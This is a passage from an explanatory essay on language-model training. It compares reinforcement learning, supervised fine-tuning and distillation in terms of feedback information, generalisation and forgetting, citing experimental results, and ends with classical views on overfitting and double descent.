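where γ is a constant, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. If the column is (1, 2, 3) and the row is (4, 5, 6), their product has the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18). Six numbers determine all nine entries, and every row is a multiple of the same row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 parameters instead of about 16.8 million. It can respond to only one pattern in the layer's input and add only one pattern to its output.

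Schulman's team trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the scores supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number. Training only the adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters, within the noise of RL. The team got similar results with a Qwen3 model on a larger, harder set of problems, where adapters of different ranks improved at almost the same rate as full training.

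In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, high-rank adapters kept up with full training on data sets of ordinary size, but low-rank ones fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, as if they had run out of capacity.

These results are consistent with the bit count but don't prove it. A small adapter would also be enough if RL only required a small change to the model, however much information the rewards contained.

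### Replies to the one-bit limit

A policy-gradient update has an entry for every parameter, but a right-or-wrong score contributes at most 1 bit of information to it. The computer calculates the gradient of a response from the model and the response alone, then multiplies it by the score. Only the score depends on whether the response was right.

*sft v rl* (2025), which works through several replies to Schulman, derives a tighter limit for groups of attempts. If each question has one correct final answer, scoring 32 attempts has at most 33 possible results, because the correct answer is either one of up to 32 different answers in the group or none of them. The group therefore supplies at most log₂ 33 bits, or about 5. By this count, the 10,000 problems in Schulman's experiment supplied at most about 50,000 bits instead of 320,000.

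The limit applies to methods that use one pass-or-fail score per rollout, as the researcher Susan Zhang pointed out. If a checker marked each of 1,000 tokens right or wrong, it could supply up to 1,000 bits. Thinking Machines agrees that the limit is not a basic property of RL, and cites algorithms that also learn to predict what the environment will do. A score with many possible values also has a higher limit, although Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from it.

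Another researcher, Rishabh Agarwal, replied that a rare success should change the model more than a common one. A one-in-a-million success supplies about 20 bits, compared with 3.32 for a one-in-ten success. But the model makes about a million attempts to find the rarer success, so the average is only about 0.00002 bits per attempt. An expert's example of the same solution supplies 20 bits at once, largely because the expert has already done the searching.

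### Bits that help with the task

A signal can carry many bits that don't help with a particular task. Predicting a web page supplies information about spelling, style and exact wording, most of which is useless for solving an equation. A score supplies very little information, but if the verifier is accurate, all of it concerns whether the model succeeded at the task.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that reinforcement learning (RL) can be more effective than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when a model has little room to store what it learns. This is because SFT trains the model on every detail of a worked solution, while in RL the effects of incidental wording tend to cancel out over many attempts.

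To test this, they trained adapters much smaller than rank 1. Each adjustable number scales a fixed, random change to the weight matrices, and many matrices share the same few numbers. With 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, RL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while SFT raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. SFT needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times as large to match RL. On six mathematics tests, RL with 196 numbers produced 87% of the gain from training the whole model.

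Thirteen trained parameters are too few to teach a model arithmetic from scratch. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems before. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. The SFT examples came from another source while the RL attempts came from the model itself, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sparse feedback.

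A few bits of relevant feedback may not be enough when a model lacks what the task requires. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 artificial problems in which a model has to diagnose a failed training run. The base model scored 0.311 on the hard problems. It scored 0.785 after SFT on 1,200 correct examples, but only 0.314 after 15 GRPO updates without SFT. Fifteen updates is very little training, but 60 updates after SFT also produced no detectable gain on problems of the same kind. The model's remaining mistakes were mostly the same in every attempt, so the attempts in a group often earned equal scores, which left few differences for GRPO to use in training.

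### Bits and the size of the change

The amount of information in a signal does not determine how much the model's behaviour changes. The answer C supplies 3.32 bits to the three-choice model whatever the step size, but one supervised update raises the probability of C from 0.1 to 0.32 with a step size of 1 and to 0.66 with a step size of 2. Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers also changed a model's accuracy far more than their storage size would suggest.

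Dense feedback does not necessarily change more parameters than sparse feedback. RL tends to change relatively few parameters substantially, which could be because its rewards are sparse or because the model learns from its own attempts. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) compares these explanations by studying on-policy distillation, which gives dense feedback on the model's own attempts. The resulting updates are also sparse, which suggests that training on the model's own attempts is at least part of the explanation.

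### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation starts with the student model writing a response. A teacher model then reads the response and calculates the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. This takes one pass through the teacher, without any new writing. The advantage of each token is

log π_T(token | text so far) − log π(token | text so far)

where π is the student and π_T is the teacher. It is positive when the teacher considers the token more likely than the student did, and negative when the teacher considers it less likely. The computer then uses these advantages in a policy-gradient update.

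The update lowers the reverse KL divergence between the two models. For three possible tokens, this is

KL(π ‖ π_T) = π(A) log(π(A) / π_T(A)) + π(B) log(π(B) / π_T(B)) + π(C) log(π(C) / π_T(C))

"Reverse" means that the student's probabilities weight the average, whereas ordinary distillation uses the teacher's. In the earlier distillation example, the student's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher's are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The tokens then have advantages of −1.25, −0.69 and +1.95, and the divergence is 0.82. The average push on the student's scores is (−0.30, +0.03, +0.28), compared with (−0.5, −0.1, +0.6) in ordinary distillation.

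In on-policy distillation, the push on token C is weaker because the student rarely produces it. If the student gave C a probability of one in a million, the push would almost disappear, while ordinary distillation would still push C's score up by about 0.7. On-policy distillation is therefore poor at introducing tokens that the student would almost never produce, so developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's responses.

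In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not consider that the ice would melt. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. A verifier would have detected only the wrong answer. Because the teacher's scores do not depend on how a response ends, developers can also train on unfinished responses.

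The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with RL, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher's written responses. The scores are percentages, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not counted |
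| RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than RL with about a tenth of the computation. It also raised pass@64 on AIME 2024 from 90.0% to 93.3%, while RL left it unchanged. That difference is one of the contest's 30 questions.

### Paying for the teacher

The 1,800 hours do not include training the teachers, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. These two much larger models had gone through four stages of training. In one of those stages, RL raised the larger model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%. The Qwen team could use the same teachers for six smaller models, but a developer who needed only one small model and had no teacher might not save any computing time.

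The figures also depend on which of the teacher's costs they include. In its experiment, Thinking Machines Lab estimated that on-policy distillation was 9 times cheaper than further SFT if the teacher's written examples already existed, and about 30 times cheaper if the developer had to pay for them. Both estimates assume that SFT would have kept improving the model at its earlier rate.

In another experiment, the same lab trained a Qwen3 base model with RL for 70 updates, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. The teacher was no larger than the student, so its size cannot explain the speed. But the lab still needed the original RL run to find the better strategy, so teaching it to a copy only added to the total computation.

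Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, measured how much the teacher's training matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL, then distilled it into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, first through SFT-like training and then through on-policy distillation. The student scored 79.3% on the MATH test, compared with 75.9% when trained directly with GRPO. Without RL, the same teacher gave equally dense feedback but produced a weaker student than GRPO did. Xu and colleagues recommend using scarce problems with checked answers to train the strongest available model, then distilling it into smaller ones.

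### More tokens, less learning

Counting tokens can greatly overstate what dense feedback contributes. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that two positions in a response may produce almost the same update, in which case the second adds little. Other positions produce distinct updates that are peculiar to a single response.

*DIAL-OPD* (2026) tested whether a student model needs feedback on every token. A Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 4 billion. The student reached 30.2% accuracy when it received feedback on every token, and 38.4% when it received feedback on a random 80% of the tokens in each response. Both runs used the same number of updates. Every share tested from 40% to 90% led to higher accuracy than using all the tokens. The student may have been too small to use all the feedback from the larger teacher,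 but using more tokens did not reliably help when the two models were the same size either.

### Models that teach themselves

Self-distillation does not require a stronger teacher. The model writes a response, then recomputes its token probabilities with extra information in the prompt, such as an error message or a correct solution. Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without that information towards the new ones, as with the hints in OpenClaw-RL.

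*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The model's function included n in the list, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, and without being shown a corrected function, the model lowered the probability of the part of its code that set the end of the list.

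Hübotter and colleagues' method reached 48.8% accuracy on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. To find out why, they averaged the token advantages in each response into a single number, like the one GRPO uses. The method still beat GRPO, so part of the gain came from the content of the feedback. Restoring separate advantages for each token improved accuracy further. In another comparison, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with correct solutions from the model's other attempts, and 48.3% with both.

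An error message can also help when every attempt fails and GRPO has nothing to learn from. On problems where the original model had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts, self-distillation needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding one. But the method depends on the model's ability to understand its own mistakes, and it did worse than GRPO when training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Training also became unstable when the teacher changed as fast as the student, so Hübotter and colleagues slowed the teacher's changes.

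When a data set includes reference solutions, the model can use those instead of error messages. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used self-distillation to match GRPO on competition mathematics while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens. They capped responses at 1,024 tokens for self-distillation and 16,384 for GRPO, so much of the saving came from being able to train on short responses. The solutions also contained far more information than GRPO's pass-or-fail scores.

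The feedback is less precise than its density suggests. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance*, an analysis of self-distillation on programming tasks, looked at the token where the teacher and student disagreed most. In 45% to 71% of cases, this token was unrelated to the program's logic and was often part of a comment or a description of the code. It was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases.

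These tokens can still affect what comes next. When only the token of greatest disagreement was replaced with the teacher's choice and the student continued from there, 9.9% of the programs were correct, compared with 13.3% when the teacher wrote the rest. A changed comment may lead the student to write different code after it, so self-distillation may help more by influencing the rest of the response than by correcting the error itself.

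*Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) warns that, without a verifier, self-distillation can reinforce sensible-looking tokens in a response that fails overall. It proposes combining the token-level feedback with a verifier's score. Hübotter and colleagues found that a similar combination helped a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose own feedback was unreliable, but slightly reduced the accuracy of one with 8 billion.

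## Whether training on rewards generalises better than training on examples

Although a pass-or-fail score gives a model far less information than a worked example, many researchers came to believe that models trained on scores handle unfamiliar tasks better than models trained on examples. This belief comes in large part from an experiment with a card game and a navigation task, but later work has traced a large part of the difference to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning.

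### A card game with changed rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model gets four cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new rule. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "east", while the test used relative ones such as "left".

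Chu and colleagues first trained the model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps taken correctly under the changed rules.

| Test | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
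| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

In all four tests, RL improved the model's performance and SFT reduced it by a larger amount. Most of the gap between them therefore comes from SFT damaging abilities the model already had. In navigation, the SFT-trained model probably kept giving compass directions after the rules had stopped allowing them.

RL also did better when only the pictures changed. Training on black cards raised the model's success on red ones from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and lowered it to 13.7% with SFT. Training in New York raised its success on routes in nine cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and lowered it to 11.1% with SFT. That test had only 18 routes, so the model went from completing 3 to completing 14 with RL and 2 with SFT.

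The result was influential because the test was clear. A player who understands the card game can easily adjust to a king being worth 13, but the SFT model could not. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that later studies found a similar pattern in models trained on mathematics, and that researchers then worked hard to explain RL's advantage and to change the SFT objective.

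However, the two kinds of training differed in more than their feedback. The SFT examples were single best answers with no trial and error, while the RL model learned from its own varied attempts. In the card game, it also received the verifier's message and could try again up to five times. With one try per game, RL improved the score under the changed card rule by only 0.48 percentage points, compared with 5.99 points with ten tries.

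Chu and colleagues also tested SFT on examples whose prompts contained earlier mistakes and the verifier's replies. The model still got worse under the changed rule, and they concluded that SFT itself was the cause, rather than its data. One alternative data set is limited evidence for that conclusion, and every example in it still used the same card values.

RL also depended on SFT in these experiments. Without it, the original model wrote long, disorganised responses that the verifier could not score, and every RL run failed. But RL could not restore the performance of a model that had already had too much SFT.

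### When SFT does generalise

Ren and colleagues studied what SFT needs to generalise to new subjects. They trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems, each with a long, correct solution written by Qwen3-32B that included its exploratory reasoning. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics, but it had improved little in some other subjects and got worse in others, as earlier studies had found.

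They then kept training for eight passes. Scores in programming, science and instruction following often fell at first, then recovered and ended above the starting level. The responses grew very long during the dip and became shorter as the scores recovered. Researchers who stopped early would have concluded that SFT does not generalise. Clear signs of overfitting appeared only with 16 passes and a large step size that never decreased.

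The choice of examples mattered as much as the length of training. The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base's scores, in percent, after SFT on different sets of about 20,000 examples. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

| Training examples | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
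| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, without the exploratory reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The human-written solutions answered the same questions, but many were short or skipped steps, and training on them lowered all four scores. Countdown, like Chu and colleagues' card game, is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT on examples that showed the search for an answer, including wrong turns and checks, improved mathematics, programming and science. This improvement is hard to reconcile with the view that SFT can only memorise.

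The model has to be capable enough to use such examples. Trained on the same mathematics data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, and the 8-billion and 4-billion models improved less. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, and kept writing long responses. Ren and colleagues suggest that weak models copy the length of the reasoning without learning how to use it.

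They also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same questions and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. But they did not match the total computation, and a larger model had written the SFT examples, so this does not show that SFT is generally better.

### Matching the number of rollouts

In GRPO, the model usually makes several attempts at each question, while an SFT data set often contains one answer to each. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much this difference matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics questions, with eight attempts at each. The model's average score rose from 42.7 to 50.9 on five mathematics tests, and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning.

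The SFT runs started again from the original Qwen2.5-7B and used examples from two sources, the stronger model Qwen3-14B and the copy of Qwen2.5-7B just trained with RL. The first runs used one correct rollout per question. Later runs used about 138,000 rollouts, to match the number in the RL run. The table shows the average general-reasoning scores.

| Source of the SFT examples | One correct rollout per question | About 138,000 rollouts |
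|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

With one rollout per question, SFT matched RL in mathematics but scored lower elsewhere. With 138,000 rollouts from the RL-trained copy, SFT reached 43.7, nearly the same as RL's 43.8. But that copy had already learned from the reward, so its examples contained the results of RL. The RL run also determined how many correct rollouts each question contributed. The same number of rollouts from Qwen3-14B raised the original score by less than 3 points.

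The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, including the benefits in other subjects, but not that SFT would have produced the same improvements without RL. In a similar case, Thinking Machines Lab transferred an RL-trained model's strategy to a fresh copy.

The best small data set took 70% of its examples from the RL-trained copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B. With 138,000 rollouts, the best split was 90% to 10%. That mixture beat RL by only 0.6 points, about as large as the uncertainty from the test questions alone, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds. On Qwen3-8B-Base, an even mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. These results suggest that the best SFT data matched RL.

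Only about 39,600 of the 138,000 rollouts had correct final answers, yet adding the rollouts with wrong answers improved general reasoning further. An AI judge rated the intermediate steps mostly correct in more than 80% of a sample of these. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of the wrong rollouts with new correct ones, the average score was 43.4, so the wrong ones had not visibly hurt performance.

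Training repeatedly on fewer rollouts, with about the same total computation, led to lower general-reasoning scores, so more computation alone did not explain the gain. This result seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that eight passes over 2,500 examples worked better than one pass over 20,000. The results may differ because Hou and colleagues' large data set already repeated each question about eight times, with a different response each time. Ren and colleagues also found that more examples helped when the number of passes stayed the same.

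### What the averages contain

Four of the twelve tests accounted for almost 90% of the 10-point average gain from RL, while five barely changed or fell slightly. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question, the score rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the original model was probably failing to give its answers in a form that could be scored. After SFT on one rollout per question from Qwen3-14B, the score was 1.1%, far below guessing. Some of the average gain may therefore come from finishing more reliably with a clear answer rather than from better reasoning. That is still useful on new tasks, but it is a smaller achievement than learning to reason about new subjects.

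Hou and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on rare solution methods. They had another model label the methods in each rollout and found 138 different methods, from modular arithmetic to arguments by symmetry. A few were very common and many were rare. Taking eight rollouts per question instead of one covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on the larger sets used those methods more often in other subjects.

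To test whether the examples caused this, they trained a model on rollouts that used only the more common methods. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers. The model trained on the full range used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. Rare methods in the training data therefore carry over to other subjects, but these counts do not show how much of the difference in average scores is due to them.

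A proof for a very small transformer shows why coverage could matter. SFT strengthens each method in proportion to how often the examples use it, so the model barely learns the rare ones. Rewarding any correct answer strengthens all the successful methods equally, so the RL model learns them all. But the proof assumes that the RL model is equally likely to use each method at the start and trains on the exact average reward. A real model may never try the methods it is unlikely to use.

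Another hidden difference may be the difficulty of the questions each method learns from. GRPO learns only from groups of answers that include both successes and failures, so it concentrates on questions of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage in models that read images to this automatic filtering, and proposes filtering SFT data as well. Hou and colleagues' results are consistent with this. SFT generalised better when they left out questions that the model had never solved during RL, even though this made the data set smaller.

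### Forgetting old abilities

A model can fail at an unfamiliar task because it learned nothing that applies there, or because training destroyed an ability it had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied the second problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for SFT and RL to compare models with similar scores on the new task. RL left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

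They could predict the forgetting without testing any old abilities. They gave the original and trained models prompts from the new task and measured the KL divergence between the two models' answers, weighted by the original model's probabilities. This measures how far the trained model has drifted from the original.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the measure on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothes. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and counted any even digit as a correct label for a picture of a 4. Drift on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, whether it had trained with SFT or RL. The size of the change in the parameters explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, drift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

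The three-choice model shows why RL tends to drift less. Suppose B and C are both correct, and the model starts with probabilities of 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. If it keeps only its correct attempts, two-thirds of them are B and one-third are C. A model trained to match those attempts has a KL divergence of 1.20 from the original, this time using the new model's probabilities as weights. A model trained by SFT on examples that always give C is also always right, but its divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that matching the original model's own correct attempts gives the smallest possible divergence for a model that is always right.

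Two further experiments suggest that how much a model forgets depends on the set of answers it learns. In one, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels for the digit task would cause the least drift and used them for SFT. The network forgot even less than it did with RL. In the other, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting.

They also separated two features of RL that SFT lacks, namely that the model learns from its own attempts and that failed attempts become less likely. On the chemistry questions, they compared four methods:

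| Method | Whose attempts? | Does it push down wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | The model's own | No | Low |
| SFT | Another source | No | High |
| SimPO, which compares right and wrong answers | Another source | Yes | High |

The results differ depending on whose attempts the model learned from. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 is in effect supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and they do not know why drift from the original model's behaviour on a new task damages unrelated abilities.

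Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) later tested a related kind of interference in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*. They trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different tasks, then combined the parameters of two copies into one model. Depending on how the parameters were combined, the resulting models lost on average 18% to 22% of their original performance with SFT and 7% to 17% with GRPO. On mathematics, the size of the parameter change was 6.5 for SFT on outside examples, 2.36 for SFT on the model's own correct attempts and 0.78 for RL. Most of the reduction therefore came from using the model's own attempts, though parameter change is only a rough guide to forgetting. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, they argue that learning from failures also helps.

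SFT can also damage safety while it improves reasoning. When Ren, Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics with long reasoning, the models became much more likely to answer harmful requests. The damage was much smaller when they trained on the same questions and final solutions without the exploratory reasoning. After training with the exploratory reasoning, 67.3% of responses to harmful requests contained attempts to justify answering, such as claiming that the answer was "for educational purposes". The share was 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training. Both training runs used SFT, so the difference came from what the examples contained.

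### What changes inside the model

Training methods that produce similar scores can change a model's internal activity in different ways. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on 47,000 mathematics problems with SFT or GRPO. They then used a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the internal activity of several models with one shared set of features, which are recurring patterns of activity. It estimates how strongly each model relies on each feature.

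The original and trained models shared most features. SFT added many features that were almost unique to the trained model and removed some of the original ones. The new features appeared early in training and then changed little. RL added fewer, and the most distinctive ones kept changing until late in training. On a test of common sense, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% with SFT but only to 76.1% with RL, which is consistent with SFT replacing more of the original model.

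Shi and colleagues then took five non-mathematical tests and looked at the questions that the RL model answered correctly and the original model did not. Across all five tests, 50 features were consistently more active after RL in the smaller model, and 16 in the larger one. Switching these features off made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the questions. Raising their activity in the original models made them answer 12.5% to 56% correctly. The effects also appeared on two tests that were not used to choose the features.

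Switching the features off gives good evidence that the RL models use them. The second result is weaker evidence because the original models had failed all of these questions, so their scores could only rise. In a multiple-choice test, any disturbance that changes the answer will sometimes produce the right one. Raising the activity of randomly chosen features instead would show how much of the gain came from chance.

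The experiment also cannot show whether the reward caused the internal differences. Only the problems were the same for the SFT and RL models, though Shi and colleagues describe the training data as identical. The SFT models copied solutions by Qwen3-32B, while the RL models learned from eight of their own attempts at each problem. Training also lasted one pass through the data, which Ren, Wang and colleagues found can be too short for SFT on long reasoning.

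Some apparent differences inside models may come from rounding. RL often seems to leave most parameters unchanged, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that this was because the usual 16-bit arithmetic rounded away very small updates. With 32-bit arithmetic, the updates were no longer sparse and performance was the same.

### How much the reward explains

Hou and colleagues' scores for Qwen2.5-7B give a rough measure of each factor. With 138,000 rollouts, changing their source from Qwen3-14B to the RL-trained copy added 7.0 points. Going from one rollout per question to about eight added 5.0 points when the RL-trained copy generated them, but only 1.8 when Qwen3-14B did. More data helped more when it came from a model close to the learner. Mixing in some of Qwen3-14B's rollouts raised the score by 1.4 points with the small data set and 0.7 with the large one. The larger sets also contained more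 varied methods, so these experiments do not fully separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

Once the source and number of rollouts matched, the remaining difference between SFT and RL was 0.1 points. A model can therefore get nearly all of RL's benefit on these tests by training on examples, without receiving a score itself. But someone still has to produce the examples, and here that depended largely on using the reward to train the model that wrote them.

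A more direct test would sample 138,000 rollouts from the original Qwen2.5-7B, use a verifier to select the correct ones, and train on those with SFT instead of RL. If this matched RL, the benefit would come mainly from selecting the model's own successes. If it fell short, repeated scoring, updating and sampling would be adding something that a single round of selection cannot. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that RL causes less forgetting mainly because it trains on the model's own attempts, but they do not establish whether this also explains how well it teaches new abilities.

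## What fitting parameters does and does not imply about generalisation

People who describe machine learning as parameter optimisation often argue that a trained model should work only near its training data, because training fits parameters to data and fitting is interpolation, which means filling the gaps between known points. They also expect a model with too many parameters to overfit, which means that it matches accidental details of its examples and does worse on new ones.

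Experts have made this mistake before. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, Boaz Barak recalls a 1992 article in which Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat called the neural networks of the time largely inadequate for hard perception problems. They reasoned from the bias-variance trade-off. A small family of models may contain no good one (bias), while a large family needs more data to narrow down (variance), so the best choice lies in between. They expected that engineers would have to build in the important features by hand, but later networks learned those features from data.

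### Pearl's claim about curve fitting

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for the mathematics of causation, told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that the achievements of deep learning amount to "just curve fitting". His point was about causes, though people often repeat it as a claim that such systems cannot generalise. Pearl separates three kinds of question: what one observation suggests about another (association), what would happen if someone acted (intervention), and what would have happened if someone had acted differently (counterfactual). Observations alone, however many, do not in general answer the second and third kinds.

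Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones. Half the patients have mild cases. Doctors give the drug to 20% of patients with mild cases and 80% of those with severe ones. The table shows the share of patients who recover, and what that share would be if a coin toss decided who got the drug.

| | Doctors choose | A coin toss chooses |
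|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 50% | 65% |
| Without the drug | 70% | 55% |

A model that fits the doctors' records learns that patients on the drug recover less often. This is true, and the model will predict new patients' outcomes correctly as long as doctors keep choosing treatments in the same way. But anyone who used the model to decide on treatment would withhold a drug that works. Recording how ill each patient was would solve the problem here, but no one can tell from the records alone which facts need recording.

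When a reinforcement learning (RL) policy is trained by acting, its choices depend only on what it observes and on chance. No hidden fact about the patient can influence both its choice and the result, so its data resemble those in the coin-toss column, and the average reward after an action estimates the effect of that action. The estimate covers only the actions the policy tries in the situations it meets, and it does not show what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment. Off-policy data can bring the original problem back, because hidden facts may have influenced both the treatment and the result in a log of doctors' decisions, even if the log includes rewards.

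A base model is trained only on observations, but much of its training text describes experiments that people carried out, so it can pick up causal facts without running any experiments itself. Pearl's argument does not imply a limit on how well a model predicts new cases from the same source. Whether there is such a limit depends on the claims about parameters and interpolation.

### Networks that can memorise

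Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested the claim about parameters in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so the network had about 33 parameters per photograph. Then they replaced every label with a random one and trained the same network again.

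The network reached 100% accuracy on its training photographs with both real and random labels. When trained on real labels, it classified about 86% of new photographs correctly, even without the usual measures against overfitting. When trained on random labels, it scored about 10%, the same as guessing. The network therefore generalised from real labels even though it had enough parameters to memorise the entire training set. Both runs used the same number of parameters, the same objective and the same algorithm, so none of these can explain the difference in accuracy on new photographs. The labels can explain it, because only the real ones contain a pattern.

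A model that fits its training data exactly can still generalise, even when some of the labels are wrong. Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, explains this with a method that predicts a point's label by averaging the labels of the nearest training examples. To weight each example, the method takes the point's distance to the nearest example left out of the average, divides it by the point's distance to the example being weighted, and takes the logarithm of the result. The weight grows without limit as the point approaches the example, so the prediction matches every training label, including the wrong ones.

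Suppose a prediction is a weighted average of 20 neighbours. Nineteen have the value 1 and an average weight of 1, and the other is an error with the value 10. At a typical distance from the error, the prediction is 1.45. At a hundredth of the distance to the 21st neighbour, it is about 2.8, and at a millionth it is about 4.8. It reaches 10 only at the faulty example. The curve therefore fits the error perfectly with a narrow spike and stays close to the right value almost everywhere else. Mitra notes that such spikes create small regions of wrong answers around mislabelled examples. This resembles the way tiny changes to a photograph can make a neural network misclassify it.

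### More parameters than examples

On the classical view, error on new data falls and then rises as a model gets larger. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias-Variance Trade-Off*, showed that it can then fall again, a pattern they called double descent. Error peaks at about the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly.

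Linear regression can show the same pattern. Suppose a model with p parameters is fitted to 100 noisy training examples whose inputs are drawn independently from a bell curve. When many parameter settings fit all the examples, the computer chooses the one whose squared parameters have the smallest sum. If the noise has a variance of 1, it adds an average squared error to new predictions of p / (99 − p) when p is less than 99, and 100 / (p − 101) when p is more than 101.

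| Parameters | Average error caused by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

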